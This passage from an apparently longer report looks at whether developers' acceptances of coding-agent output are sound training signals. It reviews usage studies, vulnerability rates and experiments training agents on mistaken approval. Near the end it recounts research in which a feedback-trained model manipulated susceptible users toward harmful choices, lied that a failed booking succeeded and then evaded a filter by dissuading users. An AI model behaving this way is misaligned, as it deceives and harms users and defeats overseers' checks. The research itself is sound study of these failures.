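But planning alone cannot account for the 6%. Even if asking for a plan doubled a developer's acceptance rate, 1.6 more planners per hundred developers would raise the average rate by at most 1.6%. Planning may be a sign of a broader skill, such as knowing the codebase well enough to say exactly what should change. Experienced developers may also give the agent tasks they know it can do, or they may now read its changes less closely. Sarkar's acceptance figures are compatible with all of these explanations.

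The skill explanation seems incomplete, because designers in the same data accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. That gap is as large as the one between two developers about fifteen years apart in experience, yet designers presumably know less than engineers about whether code is sound. They may ask for simpler changes, such as moving a button, and they can judge the result by looking at the page. Designers and veteran programmers both accept often, probably for quite different reasons, and a log of acceptances would not distinguish those reasons.

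GitHub's 2023 figures for Copilot, which was then chiefly an autocomplete tool, showed acceptance rising with months of use. In Sarkar's data, people with more years of work experience accepted fewer autocomplete suggestions. The two findings are compatible, because a developer with twenty years of work experience may have installed Copilot last week. But anyone who predicted acceptance from "experience" without saying which kind could get the direction wrong.

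A tool's average acceptance rate can rise over time without any user changing their behaviour, if users who accept fewer suggestions are more likely to quit. Suppose half of the first users accept 40% of suggestions and the other half accept 20%, for an average of 30%. If half of the second group quits after three months, the average among the remaining users is 33%.

In research described by MIT Sloan, less experienced developers at three technology companies adopted a new coding assistant more readily than their more experienced colleagues. Adoption affects how many signals each group sends, though it doesn't measure how often they accept suggestions. Together, the two findings suggest that less experienced programmers may have been over-represented in autocomplete logs and also more willing to accept suggestions.

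Jiang and colleagues studied logs from only 113 developers, who worked on 12 projects at a large technology company over six months. For each suggestion, they looked at the developer's record over the previous seven days. The developer's acceptance rate in that period clearly differed between suggestions that were accepted and those that were rejected, but the number of suggestions the developer had received did not. At this company, then, the developers who saw the most suggestions were not noticeably more likely to accept them than anyone else.

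Some of this readiness to accept suggestions seems to depend on the developer. When Jiang and colleagues removed a developer's past acceptance rate from their prediction model, its accuracy on a balanced test set fell from 92% to 88%. Removing the editor version had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to about 83%. The editor version was a stand-in for the version of the underlying AI model, and suggestions did worse in newer editors. The company attributed this to the model having learned from older code, which made it fit newer libraries less well. If a company compared this year's newcomers with last year's, its results would reflect changes like these as well as any differences between the people.

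Jiang and colleagues had no measure of experience, which they name as a limitation. Their data are also more useful for studying suggestions than for studying developers, because the tens of thousands of suggestions came from only 113 developers at one company, and each developer's suggestions resemble one another.

An average for novices may also describe very few of them. In a qualitative study of software engineers, Feng and Yun (2026) found that novices struggle between relying on AI too much and cautiously avoiding it, while experienced developers keep control by delegating in detail. If half of all novices accept 95% of an agent's work and the other half accept 35%, their average is 65%, the same as for a group in which everyone accepts 65%. The two groups would affect training very differently, because in the split group the half that accepts nearly everything has more reason to keep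 using the agent and may soon supply most of the signals. Feng and Yun also found that organisational policy constrains how engineers work with AI more than individual preference does. When an employer decides which commands an agent may run unasked, the resulting approvals reflect little of the programmer's own judgment.

### Why an acceptance rate cannot show who is careful

Programmers with few years of work experience accept more autocomplete suggestions than experienced ones, but they accept somewhat less from Cursor's agent. Newcomers to Claude Code let fewer actions through unexamined than regular users do, and under its old default settings they also interrupted less. Anthropic measured experience in sessions rather than years of work, so its data don't show whether inexperienced programmers interrupt less. None of these acceptance and interruption rates shows that novices check the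 output less.

To see why, consider what has to happen before a user rejects something. The user has to look at the work, the work has to contain a fault, and the user has to notice it. Let $t$ be the share of work that a user accepts without looking, $q$ the share that is correct, and $c$ the chance that the user notices a fault when they do look. If people reject only work in which they notice a fault, and whether they look does not depend on whether the work is correct, then

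$$\text{rejection rate} = (1-t)(1-q)\,c.$$

The acceptance rate is 1 minus this product. Trust mostly affects $t$, skill in giving instructions affects $q$, and knowledge affects $c$. Scrutiny depends on both $t$ and $c$, since a user can skip the check or do it carelessly. The three invented users below all accept 80% of the agent's work.

| User | Accepts without looking | Work that is faulty | Faults noticed when looking | Acceptance rate | Faulty work accepted (share of all work) |
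|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives good instructions and checks everything | 0% | 20% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Trusts the agent and looks half the time | 50% | 40% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Looks at everything but misses half the faults | 0% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

Experience can change all three quantities at once. Giving better instructions and trusting the tool more raise acceptance, while getting better at spotting faults lowers it. This could explain Sarkar's reversal. Autocomplete users have little influence over the quality of the suggestions, so knowing more mainly leads them to reject more. With an agent, users who know more also get better work, which can outweigh their stricter standards. But the same reversal would appear if experienced developers had simply come to trust agents and stopped checking their work, and the acceptance rates are consistent with both explanations.

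Even $q$ depends only partly on the user. Gergely reports in *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor* that users accept code from more expensive models more often. A developer whose employer pays for the best model will therefore tend to have a higher acceptance rate than an equally careful developer using a cheaper one.

Separating the three quantities requires work of known quality. In Anthropic's tester study, every planted command was dangerous, so $1-q$ is 1 and the 13.6% is a direct estimate of $(1-t)c$, the chance that a tester both looked and noticed. If ordinary users stopped dangerous commands at the same rate and refused nothing else, their 3% rejection rate would mean that about 22% of the commands were dangerous ($0.03/0.136$), which is far too many. So people must refuse many commands for reasons other than danger, or be more careful on their own machines than the testers were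 in an artificial environment, and probably both.

### How much the heaviest users send

Differences in acceptance between groups of users are fairly small, at 6% for a 6.6-year difference in experience and 14% between designers and engineers. Token use varies much more. Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that over a four-week period at Cursor, the top 10% of users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens, so the average user in this group used about 18 times as many tokens as the average user outside it.

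Code output is even more skewed at the very top. Topoleski, in *CFOs and the new economics of AI*, reports that a developer at Cursor's 99th percentile produced 46 times as many AI-assisted lines a day as the median active user. Topoleski also reports that token use, spending and AI-generated code are more unequally distributed among Cursor's users than income is in any country. Gergely puts weekly output at about 700 lines for the median, close to 9,000 for the 90th percentile and 30,000 to 40,000 for the top 1%.

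Usage is also skewed outside Cursor. WorkOS cites data from Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering teams, on 12,000 developers at 200 companies in early 2026. The median user used about 51 million tokens a month, and a user at the 90th percentile used about 380 million, more than seven times as many. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If its usage is as skewed as Cursor's, the typical user spends much less.

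But token and line counts don't measure how many signals a user sends. A heavy user may use millions of tokens on a long task and accept the result with a single click. Hollick found that token use also varies with the programming language, so some of the gap reflects the kind of code people write. Finished work is spread more evenly than tokens or lines. In Jellyfish's data, developers in the highest spending group merged 2.15 pull requests a week, compared with 0.77 in the lowest. (A pull request is a proposed set of changes, and merging it adds them to the project.) At Cursor, the 99th percentile is 46 times the median for lines but about 15 times for merged pull requests.

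This affects how much power heavy users have over the agent. In the running example, behaviour B wins over A once lenient reviewers send more than half of the signals. When the top tenth of users send two-thirds of the signals, B wins if they are all lenient and A wins if they are all careful, whatever the other users do. Suppose the company instead counts merged pull requests, and each user in the top tenth merges 2.8 times as many as a user outside it, which is roughly the ratio in Jellyfish's figures. The top tenth then send only about 24% of the signals and cannot decide the outcome alone. A company can therefore reduce heavy users' influence considerably by choosing a signal closer to finished work, without knowing who those users are.

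### Who the heavy users are

The records are better evidence of heavy users' habits than of their skill. Among Cursor's most engaged users, 86.6% had started a new agent conversation while another agent was still running, and 40.4% had done so while at least two others were running. Among users between the median and the 90th percentile, the figures were 25.2% and 3.1%. The most engaged users' accepted changes were also more often in Rust, Go and TypeScript.

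These details don't fit the idea that heavy users are beginners. Neither does a survey by the cloud company Fastly, in which senior developers reported shipping more AI-generated code than junior ones. But the survey relies on self-reports, and the most senior people on a team may also have more freedom to use agents as they like. Earlier evidence that less experienced developers adopted coding assistants more readily may reflect differences between those assistants and agents. The evidence is thin, but experienced programmers seem more likely than not to be over-represented among heavy users of agents.

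It is harder to tell whether heavy users are careful. The heaviest users of Claude Code interrupt the agent in more of its turns, so they are evidently watching some of the time, but a person with three agents running cannot watch all of them at once. Gergely also notes that the share of Cursor's developers who let agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in one month, about when two stronger models came out. That figure covers all developers rather than just the heaviest users, but it shows how quickly habits of checking can change across a user base. A company's estimates of how closely its users check the agent's work might therefore be out of date within months.

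The volume of code is probably the best evidence of how heavy users check it. A developer who generates 35,000 lines a week would have to read 875 lines an hour for forty hours to review them all, leaving no time for other work. Some of those lines never reach the finished product, and some are in routine files that nobody needs to read. Even so, developers at this level must check their code largely by running it and its tests. Hollick suggests that heavy use may have spread furthest where an agent can write code, run tests and respond to the results with less human help. Tests can be very effective at catching crashes, but they are less useful for catching a date calculation that fails in leap years, unless somebody thought to test a leap year.

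## Usage data matched with results: whether accepted work is better work

A developer who checks code only by running it will probably accept some faulty code. This skews training only if other users would have accepted less of it. Suppose every user accepts sound work 90% of the time and faulty work 30% of the time. The agent would then learn the same thing even if heavy users sent 95% of the signals. But if heavy users accept faulty work 80% of the time, their acceptances are weak evidence of quality, because these users are only about 1.1 times as likely to accept sound work as faulty work, compared with three times for everyone else.

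To tell whether accepted work is better, researchers would need to know who accepted each piece of work and, from an independent check, whether it was sound. The two closest studies each have about half of this information. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) checked the code but had little information about the users. Anthropic's study of task expertise rated the users but judged their results only from transcripts. Neither team trained an agent on the signals, so both studies address the quality of the signals rather than what an agent would learn from them.

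### How much of the agent's code users keep

Entire.io is an open-source tool that records a developer's sessions with a coding agent, links them to the resulting commits, and tracks whether the agent or the human wrote each line. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford collected almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users who had opted in to this logging on public projects.

They sorted the sessions by who wrote the committed code. In "vibe coding" sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of it, and in collaborative sessions the agent and the human both contributed. In the remaining sessions the human wrote everything and used the agent for other jobs, such as explaining code.

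Two measures describe how much of the agent's code users kept:

$$\text{coding efficiency} = \frac{\text{agent lines committed}}{\text{all lines the agent wrote}}, \qquad \text{survival rate} = \frac{\text{agent lines committed}}{\text{agent lines left after its own rewrites}}.$$

If an agent writes 100 lines, replaces 10 of them with 10 new ones, and the user commits 66, efficiency is 60% and survival is 66%.

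The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches for known patterns of insecure code, on each project before and after a commit. They counted only new warnings in files the commit had changed.

| | Vibe coding | Collaborative | Human-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 41.1% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Coding efficiency | 65.0% | 55.9% | n/a |
| Survival rate | 69.9% | 62.6% | n/a |
| Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

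Users kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding, yet that code introduced about three times as many vulnerabilities per line as collaborative code. A company that rewarded its agent for lines users keep would therefore score the less secure code higher. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher efficiency may reflect better-targeted output or lower scrutiny. Both could be true, since an agent can build exactly the page a user asked for and leave a security hole in it.

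The way the researchers defined the modes may explain part of the difference in efficiency. A user who rewrites some of the agent's lines by hand adds human lines to the commit, and once these reach 1% of the total, the session no longer counts as vibe coding. This probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Users deleted 26.7% of the agent's lines in vibe coding and 31.7% in collaborative sessions, which accounts for five of the nine percentage points. When the researchers examined 100 deletions by hand, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in the commit in any form.

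The vulnerability figures also need some care, because a single Semgrep rule produced 33% of all the warnings. The rule flags build files that refer to outside code by a label whose contents can change later. If it accounted for a third of the vibe-coding warnings and none of the collaborative ones, removing it would leave 0.31 for vibe coding and 0.15 for collaborative coding, still a factor of two. If it accounted for more than a third of the vibe-coding warnings, the gap would be smaller.

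The estimates also changed between releases of the data. In the April release, which had less than a third as many sessions, the rates were 0.76 and 0.14. Vibe-coded commits in that release also fixed more vulnerabilities (0.52 per 1,000 lines against 0.08), so some of the difference may come from the kind of work people gave the agent. Projects that handle passwords or payments, for example, offer more chances both to introduce vulnerabilities and to fix them.

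Even at the higher rate, Semgrep flagged only about one new vulnerability per 2,100 lines, so most acceptances of vibe-coded work involved no such flaw. Semgrep also does not test whether the code does what the user wanted.

### Users who object often and still miss things

In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, vibe coders pushed back about as often as other users rather than accepting whatever the agent produced. In every mode, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken in about 46% of turns. Interruption rates were also similar across modes, at 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and vibe coders put more effort into writing prompts for each line they committed.

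A language model labelled which messages were pushback, and it agreed with human experts in 79% of test cases. Labelling errors tend to make differences look smaller. If the model is right 79% of the time on both pushback and other messages, a true gap of ten percentage points between modes would appear as about six. Small differences in pushback could therefore have gone unnoticed, though probably not a large one.

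Users can object often and still scrutinize security poorly, because they object to what they can see. Someone who corrects the plan and the layout may never look at how the code handles a password. Pushback reached 74% in work on user interfaces, where a misplaced button is obvious. It was equally high in one kind of version-control debugging, but most of those messages came from Entire.io's own project. Users also seem to watch the agent's plans closely. The step at which the agent presents a finished plan made up 0.1% of its actions but was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions.

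Vibe coding is also a way of working rather than a type of user. The same person might vibe-code a throwaway script and write a payment system by hand. Baumann and colleagues had a model assign each session a persona. The most common persona in vibe coding was the "expert nitpicker" (36.7%), who has a stable goal and makes precise technical corrections. On average, a user's most common persona matched 74.5% of their sessions, though this average may include people with only one session, whose match is automatically 100%. The data therefore cannot show that one group of people accepts worse code than another.

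The sample is also unusual, because the programmers are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Programmers working on private company code may behave differently.

### Accepted changes that someone checked again

Open-source projects offer a more direct test, because a maintainer decides whether to merge an agent's pull request and anyone can examine the result later. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. They re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Of 23 rejected fixes that they managed to run, six delivered the improvement.

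On these figures, 60% of the merged fixes worked and 26% of the rejected ones did, so the maintainers' decisions carried some information about quality. The comparison is rough because the researchers sampled only merged fixes that changed a test and only rejected fixes that reported a measurement. The check on the rejected fixes was also a pilot, with three runs per fix.

Maintainers' decisions were more closely related to the project's history than to the content of the fix. The merge rate ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how often the project had merged other agent pull requests. Qi and colleagues found no such difference by type of problem or by the tests or measurements that came with a fix. If two projects at the ends of that range received equal numbers of equally good fixes, the one with the higher merge rate would supply 72% of the accepted fixes. However, agents may do better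 work in some projects, in which case a high merge rate would partly reflect the quality of that work.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests for 30 days and looked for later ones that fixed a fault in them. They found one for 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. Both percentages probably underestimate how much of the work was faulty, since somebody has to notice a fault before fixing it.

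Pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same at merge time as those that did not, which is the more discouraging result for a company hoping to filter its training data. The exception was the number of commits. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

Neither of these studies divides its results by type of user. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) does so by experience, using 22,953 agent-assisted pull requests from 1,719 people. A person who submits an agent's work has presumably found it acceptable, so the maintainer's decision is a second opinion on the work. Maintainers accepted pull requests from the less experienced half at a 31% lower rate than those from the more experienced half, and gave them 4.5 times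 as many review comments.

This is the most direct evidence that inexperienced users' approval is a poorer guide to quality, but it has a serious weakness. Asdaque and colleagues measured experience by commits per unit of account age, which reflects activity on GitHub more than skill. Very active developers are more likely to submit work to projects they maintain or whose maintainers know them, and familiarity makes acceptance more likely. The less experienced group's pull requests were also larger, with 2.15 times as many commits and 1.47 times as many changed files, which gives reviewers more to comment on. A better test would hide the submitter's name from the reviewer.

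### Expertise and success in Claude Code

Anthropic has much more data on users, with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate the user's expertise at the task from each transcript, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The ratings took into account how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round.

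Other ratings from the same transcripts measured how each session ended. A session was a "judged success" if the model rated the user's goal as achieved. A "verified success" also needed at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a matching commit, passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

Sessions rated novice reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Expertise beyond the intermediate level added little. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated users in software occupations from everyone else, so experts choosing easier jobs does not fully explain the gap.

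These results show that novices get good work from the agent less often, but not that they accept bad work more often. In the earlier formula for rejection rates, the results concern $q$, the share of work that is correct, not the chance that a user looks at a fault or notices it. If novices recognised and rejected every failure, their signals would be excellent training data despite their lower success rate.

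The measure of success also depends on how much evidence users leave. At least 77% of novice sessions were partial successes or better, compared with 91% to 92% for the other groups. Dividing the rates of verified success by these figures shows that about 19% of the novice sessions that were at least partly successful were verified successes, compared with 31% to 36% for the other groups. Novices' partial successes may have been less complete, but novices may also be less likely to run tests, commit their work or tell the agent that it worked.

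A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Two groups of users both succeed in 60% of their sessions, and in each group 20% of the successes leave a commit or a passing test. The first group confirms 30% of its successes in words, and the second confirms 10%. If confirmation is independent of the other evidence, the verified success rate is 26% for the first group and 17% for the second, even though both succeed equally often. A company that trained on verified success would learn more from users who say thanks, and users sometimes say thanks for work that has failed.

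There are hints of this in the real data. Managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupational group, slightly above software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and others 29%. For partial success or better, which doesn't require hard evidence, the figures were 89% and 88%, as one would expect if programmers were just more used to committing code and running tests.

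Another problem is that the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. If a clear, confident user makes a session look more successful than it was, the measured link between expertise and success will be stronger than the real one. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports that language models' estimates of a user's expertise on a particular question often changed from one run to the next, and notes that anyone can paste in a question full of jargon. Anthropic's model had whole sessions to read, which should help, and Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic records and a stronger model, but neither check shows whether the code worked after the session ended.

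Each rating also describes a single session. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it gives little evidence about whether someone who is a novice in one session is a careless reviewer in general.

### Failures that leave no signal

Some users respond to a failure by leaving. Anthropic looked at sessions with strong evidence of trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, and counted one as abandoned if it failed and nobody had written a line of code. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, and everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. Experts ran into trouble less often, and Anthropic estimated that their troubled tasks were worth about twice as much as the novices'. Novices therefore gave up more often, on problems that were probably more routine.

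An abandoned session of this kind contains no edit to accept, reject or undo. Among novices' troubled sessions, 60% ended in at least partial success, so about 40% failed. If 19% were abandoned, nearly half of the failures produced no feedback on any code. For other users, about 20% of troubled sessions failed and about 6% were abandoned, so the share of failures without feedback is closer to a third. A company that looked only at sessions containing code would overestimate how often troubled sessions succeed, especially for novices. It would put novices' success rate at 74% instead of 60%, and everyone else's at about 85% instead of 80%.

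The loss may compound over time, because users who give up on the product send no further signals. The people it serves worst then contribute a smaller share of the signals, so training does less to make the agent serve them better.

SWE-chat has a similar gap. If a user throws away everything the agent did, there is no commit and the session never enters the data. Baumann and colleagues calculate that their average success score of 73.2 out of 100 would drop to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and scored zero. Missing sessions could also erase the difference between modes. If vibe coders discarded the agent's entire output in one session out of seven and collaborative users never did, the true efficiency of vibe coding would be about 56%, the same as for collaborative work, assuming that discarded sessions are of average length.

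Chatbot users also leave without complaining. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a model examine 100,000 public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the user abruptly ends the conversation without explanation.

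The 79% figure is high partly because most of these conversations consisted of a single message, which left the user no chance to complain. Potts and Sudhof found that the invisible share fell to 50% in longer conversations. They also tested newer models on 2,000 of the old prompts, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost guaranteed because the test had no user replies. Of the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures, perhaps because programmers can spot mistakes and are willing to point them out. Invisible failures may therefore be less common with coding agents than with chatbots, although a growing share of coding agents' users are not programmers.

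A company could treat leaving as a negative signal, but it would have to distinguish users who gave up from those who got an answer and closed the window. Anthropic's definition avoids most of that confusion by requiring evidence of trouble and that the agent wrote no code. However, it misses users who give up after the agent has written useless code, and those who leave satisfied with code that doesn't work.

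## Experiments that train models on mistaken approval

Several researchers have trained language models on mistaken approval, such as when a user leaves satisfied with broken code, and measured what the models learned. Most simulated the users, which makes it easier to tell which approvals were mistaken.

### A shopping agent that trains every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. The agent was a small language model, Alibaba's Qwen3 with either 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each day it attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to the attempts. A rule or program called the judge then chose which attempts were worth copying, and overnight training made the agent more likely to repeat them. Kongsilp regularly tested the agent on tasks that never appeared in training. He completed 127 runs of this cycle, the longest covering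 a simulated year.

Most runs used WebShop, a mock online store in which the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches a request. Exam scores range from 0 to 100, depending on how well the purchases match the requests. The untrained agent scored about 13, mainly because in about 80% of tasks it ran out of steps without buying anything.

Kongsilp first compared several judges over two weeks, with five runs each (one self-judging run crashed). The user in this experiment reacted plainly to what the agent had bought.

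| Judge | What it goes by | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user gave, read without error | 41.6 |
| Self-judgment | The agent's review of its own attempt | 27.0 |
| Self-judgment with comments | The same review, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| None | No training | 14.2 |

The self-judging agents learned quickly and then got worse. After a week they averaged 55 without the user's comments and 45 with them, compared with 62 for the agent that learned from true outcomes. By the end of the second week, every self-judging run had dropped below its one-week score. In a separate set of runs, Kongsilp continued the version with comments for a year, and it finished at 5, below its starting score. One likely reason is that between 17% and 47% of the lessons in self-judging runs were failures the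 agent had mistaken for successes. Training on those makes the agent fail more often, which gives it more failures to misjudge the next day.

In this experiment, the user called an item perfect only when it was. Such stated verdicts were rare, and no run got more than seven lessons in two weeks. Three of the five runs still reached 54 to 61, while the other two stayed close to the starting level.

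A few lessons had such a large effect because the agent mostly had to learn one thing, to complete the purchase. Two weeks of training on true outcomes raised the share of exam tasks in which it bought something from 19% to 99%, but the average quality of its purchases did not improve. A coding agent has much more to learn, so it may improve or fail less abruptly.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

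Kongsilp then tried a judge called a "feedback sense". This is a second small model that reads the request and the user's reaction but never sees what the agent did. Its weights stay fixed during a run, so the agent's training cannot loosen its standards. It rates each attempt as exactly right, acceptable, partly wrong, wrong or unclear, and only an attempt rated exactly right or acceptable becomes a lesson. Kongsilp built three versions:

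- Version 1 learned from about 45,500 reactions, most of them from chatbot conversations that already had satisfaction labels. It took warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise.
- Version 2 learned from the labels of a much larger model, which also wrote extra examples of hard cases such as sarcasm and polite complaints. Kongsilp set its threshold so that it would misread at most 3% of negative reactions as approval.
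- Version 3 first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and rates the attempt only if it is. Thanks for trying, sarcasm and moving on without a word all count as unclear.

Version 1 did fairly well with the plain-spoken user. Four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 after two weeks, and the fifth scored 6.

For version 2, Kongsilp wrote a more lifelike user. If the agent bought nothing, this user politely gave up about half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise stayed silent. After a perfect purchase, the user praised or simply accepted it only about 60% of the time. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 of the agent that learned from true outcomes. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after a single night and never recovered.

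Each of the three had learned that night from one to three failed attempts that ended with the user politely giving up, which version 2 had rated as successes. In one case, the user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and version 2 gave the attempt its top rating with 92% confidence. Once an agent had learned to stop buying, nearly all its lessons came from failures (96% to 100% in the collapsed runs).

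A rough calculation makes the collapses look unsurprising. An agent that buys nothing in 80% of tasks fails this way 24 times on its first day, and about 12 of those failures end in a polite give-up. In a later test on recorded reactions, version 2 read 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success. At that rate, the agent would be trained on about two failures as if they were successes on the first day. The 3% target was an average over many kinds of negative reaction, but an agent that fails this often mostly gets one kind, for which the error rate was about five times the target.

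The weighting of lessons may have made the problem worse. Each step counted as a separate training example, a small-scale form of event weighting, so a failed attempt that used all 15 steps carried about as much weight as four successful purchases of three or four steps each. Kongsilp repeated the experiment, counting every lesson once and training only after five new lessons. Two of the five runs still collapsed, down from three. With so few runs, that difference is weak evidence that the changes helped.

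### A stricter reading, with fewer lessons

Version 3 fixed most of the misreading, misclassifying only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints in the recorded reactions as success. It also missed more genuine approval. It detected 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for version 2. By the same rough calculation, about one run in nine should learn a bad lesson on its first day. One of the five did, and that agent's score fell to 0 and stayed there. The other four scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, compared with 63 when training used true outcomes.

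The test slightly favours version 3, because Kongsilp built that version after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling instructions included a thank-you message almost identical to one that had fooled version 2.

Kongsilp then extended the runs to 60 days. The four good agents' scores fell from 36–44 on day 30 to 9–22 on day 60, while the agent that learned from true outcomes still scored about 62. The share of failures among the four agents' lessons stayed low, at 2% to 10%, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the agent that learned from true outcomes.

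Kongsilp leaves the cause open but doubts that scarcity alone explains the decline, because version 1's agents held their gains with even fewer lessons. That comparison doesn't rule scarcity out, since version 1's runs ended after two weeks, when version 3's agents were also still doing well. Repetition might have contributed, because each night the agent trained again on its 40 to 50 most recent lessons. At two new lessons a day, a lesson stays in rotation for about three weeks, compared with about two days at 20 a day. Kongsilp suggests limiting an agent with true outcomes to two lessons a day, which would show whether scarcity is enough to cause the decline.

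A filter that keeps only clear verdicts favours users who say when they are satisfied, as does Anthropic's measure of verified success. If experienced users are terser than newcomers, a company that filtered this way would learn less from the experienced ones.

### How much the bad lessons explain

Kongsilp pooled the 97 two-week WebShop runs in which the agent learned anything and compared the share of failures among its lessons with its final score. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a higher share of failures always went with a lower score.

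This figure overstates the relationship because the runs that used true outcomes all had no failed lessons and high scores. Without those runs, the correlation is −0.61. The correlation is also partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures, so poor performance causes failed lessons as well as resulting from them. Among the self-judging runs alone, the share of failures only weakly separated good runs from bad ones.

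The first night gives better evidence, because all the agents start from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used the feedback sense, seven took in a failed lesson on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended below 28, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. This still isn't a controlled test, because Kongsilp did not choose which runs would get the bad lesson. Planting one failed lesson in some runs but not others would settle the question with little extra work.

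### When the customer cannot see the result

Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes flight bookings and shop orders in a database. WebShop's user always knew what the agent had bought, but the simulated customer in τ²-bench, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation and not the database. Version 3 judged how each conversation ended, and 80% of the 444 conversations it accepted as lessons were failures.

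Version 3 had interpreted the customers' reactions correctly. They thanked the agent sincerely because they couldn't see that it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. However carefully they read, their chance of noticing a fault, as used in the earlier formula for rejection rates, was close to zero for anything that happened only in the database. Filtering reactions by their wording can't help with this, and neither can giving more weight to attentive customers.

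Before any training, version 3 detected approval after 30% of failed airline conversations but only 6% of successful ones. Kongsilp notes that the right answer to some airline requests is a refusal. That probably explains part of this pattern, since customers have little reason to thank an agent that refuses them but get what they asked for when it breaks the rules. For shop orders, the approval signal worked as intended, appearing after 50% of successes and 6% of failures.

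The larger model's performance declined the most. Over 30 days, its success rate fell from 23% to 4% across all exam tasks and from 25% to 2% on the airline tasks. The smaller model was trained on an equally bad set of lessons, but its performance hardly changed on the tasks it practised. Each condition had only three runs, and the exams were small.

Training on true outcomes did not fully solve the problem either, since the larger model's overall success rate still fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, where it succeeded more often, even though it had more than twice as many shop tasks to practise on. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it never practised. Evidently, correct signals can also be unrepresentative if they come mainly from work an agent already does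 well.

### Different behaviour for different users

Kongsilp's shopping agent learned a single way of working to use with everyone, as the agent in the running example must. An agent that could tell reviewers apart would get the most acceptances by using A with careful reviewers and B with lenient ones. The share of signals from each group would then affect how fast the agent learned, but not what it finally did.

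Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn to do this even when the susceptible group is tiny. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, users talk to a therapy chatbot about problems such as being tempted to take drugs. Most users reward sensible advice, but a minority reward encouragement to give in. Background notes on each user contain hints about whether they are independent or easily convinced.

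When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged those users' harmful plans and gave everyone else ordinary advice. The result also held when the notes did not mention that the user was gullible.

The training method may help explain how 2% could be enough. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) write in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that each round collects 160 conversations and trains on only the ten best-rated and the ten worst-rated. At 2%, about three of the 160 conversations would be with susceptible users. If all three were among the ten best-rated, they would make up 30% of the positive examples. A company that trained only on its users' most enthusiastic reactions would amplify the influence of small groups in the same way.

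Such behaviour is hard to detect from average scores. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data.

Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, with mixed results. In one scenario, a travel-booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. The model being trained first learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The filter stopped the lying, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter caught less often.

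The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and a language model supplied the ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that the ratings need only be realistic for a small minority of real users. That is a fair argument that the behaviour could arise, but it leaves open how often it would.

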